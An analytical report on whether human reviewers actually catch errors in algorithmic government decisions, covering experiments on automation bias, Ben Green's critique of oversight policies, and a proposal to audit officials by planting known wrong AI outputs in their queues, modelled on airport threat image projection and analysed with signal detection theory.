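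Reviewers could still fail to correct many of an algorithm's errors despite the lack of evidence for automation bias, because the test compared the algorithm with a human expert. Suppose 40% of participants follow a wrong prediction about a teacher from the majority and 55% follow one about a teacher from a minority, whether it comes from an algorithm or an expert. The test would find no automation bias, and selective adherence would account for the difference of 15 percentage points. But reviewers would still fail to correct at least 40% of the errors. An auditor needs that figure to judge whether the check works, even if people trust experts just as much.

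The third study took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and had used a risk model with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made civil servants more aware of algorithmic discrimination. If so, awareness can reduce selective adherence, which would be an argument for training. But they had not tested civil servants before the scandal, so the difference could also come from the kind of people who took part. Participants who recognised the purpose of the experiment may also have behaved better than usual. Even if the scandal does explain the result, its effect could fade over time, so one good result would not show that the civil service has solved the problem.

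In an experiment by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), which Gaudeul and colleagues cite, police officers tended to follow AI advice that matched their professional intuition. Explanations did not increase their trust in the advice.

Such results are easy to overinterpret. Suppose that a lender without advice chooses a German over an Italian 60% of the time, and that advice shifts the lender's choices by five percentage points toward the recommended applicant. The lender then agrees with the software 65% of the time when it recommends the German, but only 45% of the time when it recommends the Italian. This 20-point gap comes entirely from the preference the lender already had. The advice had the same effect in both cases, so the gap isn't evidence that the lender trusts advice selectively.

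An experiment needs a group that decides without advice to separate selective adherence from ordinary prejudice, and the Joint Research Centre's experiment had one. The conference paper on it, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), concluded that participants followed the discriminatory version more often when it matched their own preferences. But those preferences mattered about as much when participants had no advice. This looks more like ordinary prejudice alongside weak advice than like selective adherence.

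If officials apply their prejudices with or without the software, an agency will achieve little by changing how the software presents advice. But if a biased score makes officials more confident in a stereotype, hiding the score until they have recorded a first judgement could help.

### Why the results may not carry over to a government office

Some features of these experiments probably make reviewers look worse than they are at work. The Joint Research Centre asked bankers to predict how strangers would behave in a game and recruiters to predict who was quick at addition, so their professional experience was of little use. They also had only the six facts that the software used. Child protection staff in Allegheny County had other evidence to compare with the score, and without such evidence a reviewer has little chance of catching the software's factual errors.

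Other features of the experiments are likely to make reviewers look better than they would in practice. Participants had only 12 choices to make, and the researchers excluded anyone who finished in under five minutes. A benefits office cannot exclude officials who hurry through hundreds of waiting files. Participants in the Dutch experiments were given the evidence that contradicted the prediction, but an official may have to request a document or telephone someone to find it.

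The low stakes could have made the professionals either more or less likely to follow the software than they would be at work. They earned an average bonus of about €4 to €6 and answered anonymously, and nobody would appeal against their decisions or ask them to explain one to a supervisor. An official who expects to answer for a mistake may check more carefully, or may follow the software because that is easier to defend afterwards. The judges followed more recommendations to detain defendants just before an election, which suggests that the second reaction does occur.

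Participants in the experiments also decided alone, whereas in German lending, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG, front-desk staff, risk analysts and outside agencies work alongside automated models. A colleague can catch an error the first reviewer missed, but people may also check less carefully if they expect someone else to do it. In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, a later research agenda, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call for taking the organisational and institutional challenges of these tools as seriously as the cognitive biases.

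An auditor can narrow the gap between the laboratory and the office by running an experiment inside the agency, with its own officials, software and old files, and testing the conditions that differ between the two. For example, the auditor could give a random half of the officials 10 files an hour and the other half 30. If they correct 60% of the wrong flags at the slower pace and 35% at the faster one, the agency has learned that its staffing affects how well the check works. The auditor could also vary whether officials see an explanation, have had training or must justify their decisions to a supervisor. The same design would work for a language model that summarises files, with the auditor leaving an important document out of some of the summaries.

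### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some ban decisions made only by software, while others insist that officials keep their discretion or require their involvement to be meaningful. Green's argument against these policies has three steps:

1. People are often unable to perform the oversight that the policies assign to them.
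2. The policies nonetheless make flawed algorithms seem acceptable, and allow agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the harm.
3. Agencies should therefore have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show with evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it. The public should be able to review this justification, and a democratic body should have to approve it.

The evidence for the first step is good, but only for some tasks. The Joint Research Centre's participants rejected discriminatory advice no more often than fair advice. The passport officers who checked lists of similar faces also did badly, as did most of the judges who overrode an algorithm in the mid-Atlantic city. But the staff in Allegheny County corrected some serious errors.

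Reviewers seem to do better when they have information that the software lacks, and probably also when they find out whether they were right. One could therefore argue that agencies should improve oversight instead of giving up on it, for example by giving officials more time, better access to documents and regular feedback. But such changes have had mixed results. Short courses in comparing faces did not improve accuracy, and explanations did not help the Dutch police officers decide which advice to trust. An agency therefore can't answer Green's objection just by promising to train its reviewers.

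Laboratory experiments cannot test the second step, because it concerns how institutions behave. Agencies do cite human review to defend their systems. The Home Office did so after tests found bias in police face searches, and DWP does so when critics question its fraud model. These examples fit Green's claim, but they do not show that the agencies would have withdrawn the systems without human review, because they might have found another defence.

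A legal requirement for human oversight can also help expose a weak system. Such a requirement gave the Dutch data protection authority a ground for objecting to the tax administration's risk selection. Whether the rule legitimises a system or restrains it depends largely on whether anyone checks that the oversight is real. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, notes that people increasingly see human involvement as a necessary safeguard. Green's concern becomes more serious if that belief spreads faster than the evidence for it.

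People who work on fraud control support the third step. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, argues that pilots and audits of fraud detection should examine how staff use a risk score as well as whether it is accurate. Green's proposal goes further, because it would bar an agency from introducing the system without such evidence.

This standard may be too expensive. Many small agencies handle too few cases for a trial that could reliably detect a modest change in errors, and even Dane County's trial could not do so. But not every agency needs such a trial. A test on old files with known outcomes is much cheaper, and a county that buys the same software as 20 others could share the cost with them. The amount of evidence required could also depend on the possible harm, so a tool for sorting letters would need less than one that influences who goes to jail.

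Evidence from before the launch may not hold afterwards. Officials in a pilot know that someone is watching and may have fewer files to review, so an agency could pass Green's test and still have ineffective oversight two years later. The agency would need to repeat the test after the launch, particularly when workloads rise or experienced staff leave.

The proposal also requires evidence to justify using an algorithm, but none for letting officials continue to decide alone. Without advice, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment chose no better than chance and favoured Germans. If an algorithm would reduce such errors even with a useless human check, blocking it could leave people worse off. Green's first stage partly addresses this by requiring the agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate. That assessment should include the errors officials make now. An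 agency that can show the algorithm would greatly reduce those errors has a good case for using it, but it should not describe the official as a safeguard if the evidence shows otherwise.

### Reasons for a human decision other than accuracy

Some defenders of human oversight would keep it even if it prevented no errors. *Better Together?*, a legal article on the AI Act that shares its main title with the child protection experiment mentioned earlier, treats human involvement as a political and moral choice that people may still want to make if machines become able to oversee other machines. Someone who loses a benefit may want to explain an unusual situation to a person who can understand it. Many people also think a public official should take responsibility for a decision to detain someone, however good the prediction behind it.

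These reasons do not depend on error rates, so experiments on accuracy cannot refute them. They would justify human decisions even in tasks where software makes fewer mistakes, and Green's first step does not address them. But they don't justify a procedure just because it includes an official. For a claimant to have a hearing, someone must read their explanation, and an official must be able to change the result to take real responsibility for it.

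An agency that relies on these reasons can therefore also provide evidence for them. An auditor could check how many claimants had a chance to respond before the decision, whether officials opened what the claimants sent, and how often new information changed the result. The auditor could also ask a sample of claimants whether they knew whom to contact and whether they received an answer to the point they raised. An agency might do well on all of these checks even if its officials miss most of the software's errors. It could then truthfully tell claimants that a person will hear them, but not that this person will protect them from a wrong score.

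## Planting known errors to measure reviewers, as airport screening does

Airports test their security staff during ordinary shifts rather than in a separate experiment like the Joint Research Centre's. Now and then, the X-ray machine adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. To test officials who review AI output, an auditor could similarly add invented cases with deliberately wrong output to their normal work.

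### How airports use threat image projection

The airport technique is called threat image projection. Software inserts an image from a library of prohibited items into the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener reports the item, the software displays a message that it was a test. The hit rate is the share of planted items that a screener reports. Real bombs are so rare that, without these tests, most screeners would never find out how good they are at spotting one.

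At many airports in the European Union, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass an image test before they can return to work. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has a similar rule and keeps its minimum secret. According to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, managers check the scores every month. TSA headquarters also uses the scores to maintain the picture library. It may replace a picture that nearly every screener spots, and it checks whether one that screeners often miss is unrealistically difficult.

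In 2013 nearly 14% of American airports submitted no scores, partly because new X-ray machines could not run the software and some older ones could not send their data automatically. GAO left the scores out of its report, partly because it considered them unreliable. TSA accepted GAO's recommendation to collect complete results and analyse them nationally.

Even complete scores would probably overstate screeners' performance. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 test images from a European airport where the average hit rate was 88%. The screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic. Some showed a weapon passing through another object or lying at an odd angle, and others showed it where no attacker would put it, such as on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of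 the images in which the software had added the weapon to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the weapon added to a bag.

An item that looks out of place is usually easier to find, so screeners probably miss a larger share of real weapons than of planted ones. The scores are more useful for comparing screeners, because screeners with high hit rates also do better in a separate certification test.

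### Planting wrong output in an office's queue

An auditor could plant cases like these:

- In a benefits office, an honest claim with a fraud flag and bank statements that show the flag is wrong.
- In a visa office, an application that meets every requirement, with a high-risk rating based on another person's earlier refusal.
- In a police force, a list of similar faces that does not include the person in the probe image.

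The auditor must also plant cases with correct output, because an official who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. An airport can use ordinary bags for this, since nearly all of them are harmless, but a benefits office does not know which of its ordinary flags are correct.

The closest model comes from medicine. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital over nine months. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 50 of the patients, and the other 50 had stayed healthy for at least two years. The researchers gave each case a fictitious name, date of birth and patient number, and kept it out of the official records. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases. None said they had recognised a planted case,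 although all had agreed to take part in a study.

Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use the method for routine audits. An auditor of a benefits office could adapt it as follows:

1. Take closed cases whose correct answer is now certain, for example because a court settled them.
2. Change the names and other identifying details, and attach the wrong or correct output.
3. Send the cases to officials through the normal queue.
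4. Record each decision and stop it before it leads to a payment, a letter or an entry in the official statistics.

The auditor, not the office's managers, should keep the list of planted cases, so that nobody can warn the staff. This test shows whether officials reach the right answer, while the before-and-after test proposed for OXREC shows only whether the score changes their minds.

### Separating good judgement from readiness to reject

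Suppose reviewer A catches 60% of the wrong outputs and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones. Reviewer B catches 90% and wrongly rejects 35%. B may be better at recognising errors, or may just be more willing to reject outputs.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint or ambiguous signals, can separate the two explanations. It assumes every output makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Wrong outputs cause more suspicion on average, but some cause less than some sound outputs do. The reviewer rejects any output that raises their suspicion above a personal threshold. Reviewers who lower their threshold catch more errors but also reject more sound outputs.

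The reviewer's ability to tell the two apart, called d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion caused by wrong outputs and by sound ones, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects. The function z converts a percentage into the point on the standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

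| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 35% |
| z(hit rate) | 0.253 | 1.282 |
| z(false alarm rate) | −1.645 | −0.385 |
| d′ | 1.90 | 1.67 |

Reviewer A is slightly better at telling wrong outputs from sound ones, despite missing four times as many errors. If A lowered the threshold for flagging an output until A's false alarm rate matched B's 35%, A would catch about 93% of the errors. If B raised the threshold to match A's false alarm rate, B would catch only about 51%.

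Although A has a higher d′, B may currently be more useful. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, A misses 40 errors and wrongly rejects 45 sound outputs, while B misses 10 and wrongly rejects 315. B does less harm only if missing an error is more than nine times as bad as rejecting a sound output. That may well be the case when a missed error means that police arrest the wrong person. The agency has to decide where the threshold should be, and it can use the test to find out what threshold its staff are using.

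The theory also explains why an agency should not copy the airports' practice of scoring only hits. If officials must retrain after missing too many planted errors but face no penalty for false alarms, they can protect themselves by rejecting more of the system's outputs, which would raise their hit rate without improving d′.

The formula assumes that a reviewer's suspicion varies as much for wrong outputs as for sound ones. If this is false, d′ depends partly on the threshold, and comparing a cautious reviewer with a suspicious one becomes less reliable. The auditor could check the assumption by asking reviewers to rate their confidence in each decision. The formula also fails for rates of 0% and 100%, where z is infinite. A common solution for a reviewer who catches every planted error is to count half an error as missed, which gives a hit rate of 97.5% for 20 errors and 99.5% for 100.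 The reviewer tested on 100 errors therefore gets a higher d′ than the one tested on 20, even if both have the same false-alarm rate.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who oversee AI, treating inaccurate or unfair outputs as the signals they need to detect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) builds on this account and divides oversight into monitoring (noticing a problem) and intervention (acting on it). An auditor should therefore let officials record doubts separately from decisions. If officials doubted 80% of the planted errors but changed only 50%, the agency should look at their authority and workload before it pays for more training in spotting errors.

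To monitor a system successfully, officials must also be able to find the relevant evidence. If nothing in the file contradicts a planted error, missing it reflects the design of the file rather than the official's performance. The auditor can check for this by asking a few experts to review the planted cases with the same documents and unlimited time. If the experts can't find an error either, missing it should not count against the staff.

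### How many planted cases an audit needs

If officials catch 70 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their hit rate is about 60% to 78%. That is precise enough to show that the office misses a substantial share of wrong outputs. A single official who catches 7 of 10 has a much wider interval, about 40% to 89%, so an agency should not discipline anyone based on such a small test.

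Comparing reviewers' judgement takes even more cases. Suppose reviewers A and B each receive 100 wrong and 100 sound outputs and get the results in the table. The difference in d′ is 0.23, but its standard error is about 0.33, so the auditor could not say who is better at telling wrong outputs from sound ones. There would be no real doubt, though, that B is more inclined to reject outputs.

As with DUO's staff, the auditor could use files that differ only in the person's name to see whether officials clear wrong flags less often for a minority. If officials cleared 80% of wrong flags for one group and 60% for the other, the auditor would need about 80 wrong flags per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An official should not receive both versions of a file, because the repetition would reveal the test.

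### Why reviewers miss rare errors

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a 2005 experiment in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for prohibited items in artificial images of baggage. The share of items that people missed was four times as high when 1% of the images contained one as when 50% did. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

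An auditor who plants many errors therefore makes errors more common, and may overestimate the share that reviewers catch in ordinary work. Evans and colleagues saw a similar difference when six of the radiologists later reviewed the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% in ordinary work.

People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they become more reluctant to report anything. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one were 1.8 standard deviations higher, though small studies may have exaggerated this difference. Their d′ did not reliably change. An auditor who plants too many errors should therefore trust the hit rate less than d′.

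However, d′ from a test full of errors may not apply to ordinary work either. The radiologists' pooled results give a d′ of about 1.4 in ordinary work and 1.8 in the laboratory. With only 50 cancers, this difference could be due to chance, and the two settings also differed in other ways.

Planted cases can also change how people search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary images contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 images that all contained one, and gave feedback on them, the students also found more of the Ts in the ordinary images. In a further experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit was mainly for the kind the researchers planted more often. If an auditor plants only wrong incomes, officials may become better at checking incomes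 but no better at noticing that a file belongs to someone else.

This would be useful as training, but it may also lead reviewers to see errors where there are none. Chen and Howe compared pairs of people who searched the same images with single searchers who also received many planted targets. The planted targets raised both hits and false alarms, without convincing evidence of a better d′, the measure of how well searchers distinguish targets from non-targets. In a benefits office, this would mean officials clearing more honest claimants but also more fraudsters.

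The best remedy is to plant cases slowly. The added mammograms raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, so cancer remained rare. Suppose a large benefits office reviews 50,000 outputs a year, of which 1,000 are wrong. Planting 100 wrong and 100 sound outputs over the year would raise the error rate only from 2% to 2.2%. In an office with 1,000 outputs and 20 errors a year, the same test would raise it from 2% to 10%. Small offices that use the same software could each plant a few cases and combine the results, but the combined results would tell each office little beyond the average.

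Most of this evidence comes from searching images, which is a different task from reading a benefit file. Caruso and colleagues found that rarity had a larger effect when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. They also cite an experiment on matching unfamiliar faces in which rarity made people miss more mismatches only when they received such feedback. Officials who seldom learn whether their decisions were right may therefore be less affected by rarity than airport screeners. An auditor who wants to measure ordinary performance should wait until the end of the test to tell officials how they did.

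### When staff recognise a test or work harder

Some airport screeners recognise planted weapons because they look artificial. Officials might similarly spot an invented claimant who has no tax record or never phones to ask about a payment. The auditor can create matching entries in the databases that officials consult and have someone answer the claimant's phone. Afterwards, officials can try to pick out the planted cases from a mixed set. If they do no better than chance, they probably did not recognise the cases during the test.

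If some officials recognised the tests, the auditor should report the results both with and without the recognised cases. Officials who check the tax record are the most likely to discover that a claimant does not exist, so leaving those cases out would understate the performance of the most careful staff.

People also tend to work harder when someone is watching. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which filming people improved their detection overall, though they still missed rare targets more often than common ones. Testing staff in secret would avoid this effect, but it could damage their trust in the agency. A reasonable compromise is to tell them that planted cases will appear during the year, but not when.

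The auditor can then compare the override rate and the time per file before and after the announcement. If officials used to reject 6% of outputs and spend four minutes on each file, and now reject 12% and spend seven, the test has measured them when they were more careful than usual. This is less of a problem if an agency keeps planting cases indefinitely, as airports do, because officials will take the extra care in their ordinary work for as long as the tests continue.

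### Building cases with a known answer

Closed cases are the easiest source of realistic files, but they are not typical. A claim settled by a court may have better documents than most, and proven fraud cases leave out the fraud that investigators missed. If the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, the test will overstate how well the office catches errors. Auditors can copy the kinds of error the software has made, such as the missing family histories in Allegheny County, and check that officials spend about as long on planted files as on ordinary ones.

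The auditor should also keep some cases unchanged from year to year. If the agency replaces all the easy cases, as TSA may do with easy pictures, the hit rate can fall even if the staff have not got worse. But officials may start to recognise cases that stay in use too long.

Many decisions have no answer that everyone accepts. Nobody can say for certain whether an offender's risk was 28% or 32%, or whether a hotline worker should have sent an investigator to a particular family. Auditors can plant only factual errors, such as another person's conviction in the file, or have several experts judge each case independently and keep only the cases on which they agree. Both methods exclude the difficult cases, where good judgement matters most, so a high score would not show that officials handle them well.

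Unfair outputs present a related problem because definitions of fairness conflict, as Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) note in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*. An official who reads one file at a time also can't see that the software flags one group far more often than another, so planting individual errors can't test whether anyone would notice such a pattern. To test this, the auditor could give supervisors invented monthly statistics, some with a disparity and some without, and see which ones they question.

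### Keeping the test away from real people

A planted case must never put a real person at risk. The airport software adds a fake weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag, which is acceptable because the screener quickly learns that the weapon is not real. An auditor should not alter a real claimant's score, because an official who misses the error might refuse the claimant's benefit. Some airports use a safer version in which the whole image, including the bag, comes from a library. Auditors can similarly use invented benefit files.

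When testing police face searches, a planted list should contain only volunteers' faces or artificial ones, because an operator who picks the wrong face could otherwise make an innocent person a suspect. The force must also keep the result from investigating officers unless they are part of the test. Agencies that retrain their models on officials' decisions, as DWP does, must remove the planted cases from the training data.

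The test can still harm real claimants if it makes them wait longer. At 20 minutes each, 200 planted files take about 67 hours of officials' time. The agency can pay for extra hours, at a modest cost for a large office but a considerable one for an office with three reviewers.

Building the cases and analysing the results also takes specialist staff. Langer and colleagues contrast such tests with checklists, which might cover whether staff have had training or whether the software has a stop button. Checklists are cheap, but oversight that doesn't work can pass them. The researchers suggest combining the two, for example by testing staff when the checklist gives no clear result. Testing only then would miss an office with perfect paperwork and inattentive reviewers, so for decisions about liberty or income an auditor should run the test even if the office passes the checklist.

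### Whether any public body has tried it

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published example of a public body planting wrong AI output among its reviewers' cases, although an agency could have done so without announcing it. The Dutch civil servants and the Joint Research Centre's professionals took part in experiments, not tests hidden in their daily work. DWP's control cases are real requests, and DWP does not know the correct answers in advance.

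*Human review*, part of the AI auditing toolkit from Britain's data protection authority (the ICO), suggests "mystery shopping" as one way for organisations to check whether human review is meaningful. The toolkit describes exercises in which "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI". Taken literally, this would test only reviewers who had already disagreed with the AI, so it would miss those who approve everything. A useful version would give wrong output to every reviewer.

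DWP would be a good place to try it. Officials there already receive unmarked control cases, so the main extra work would be to write the invented claims and make sure nobody pays them.
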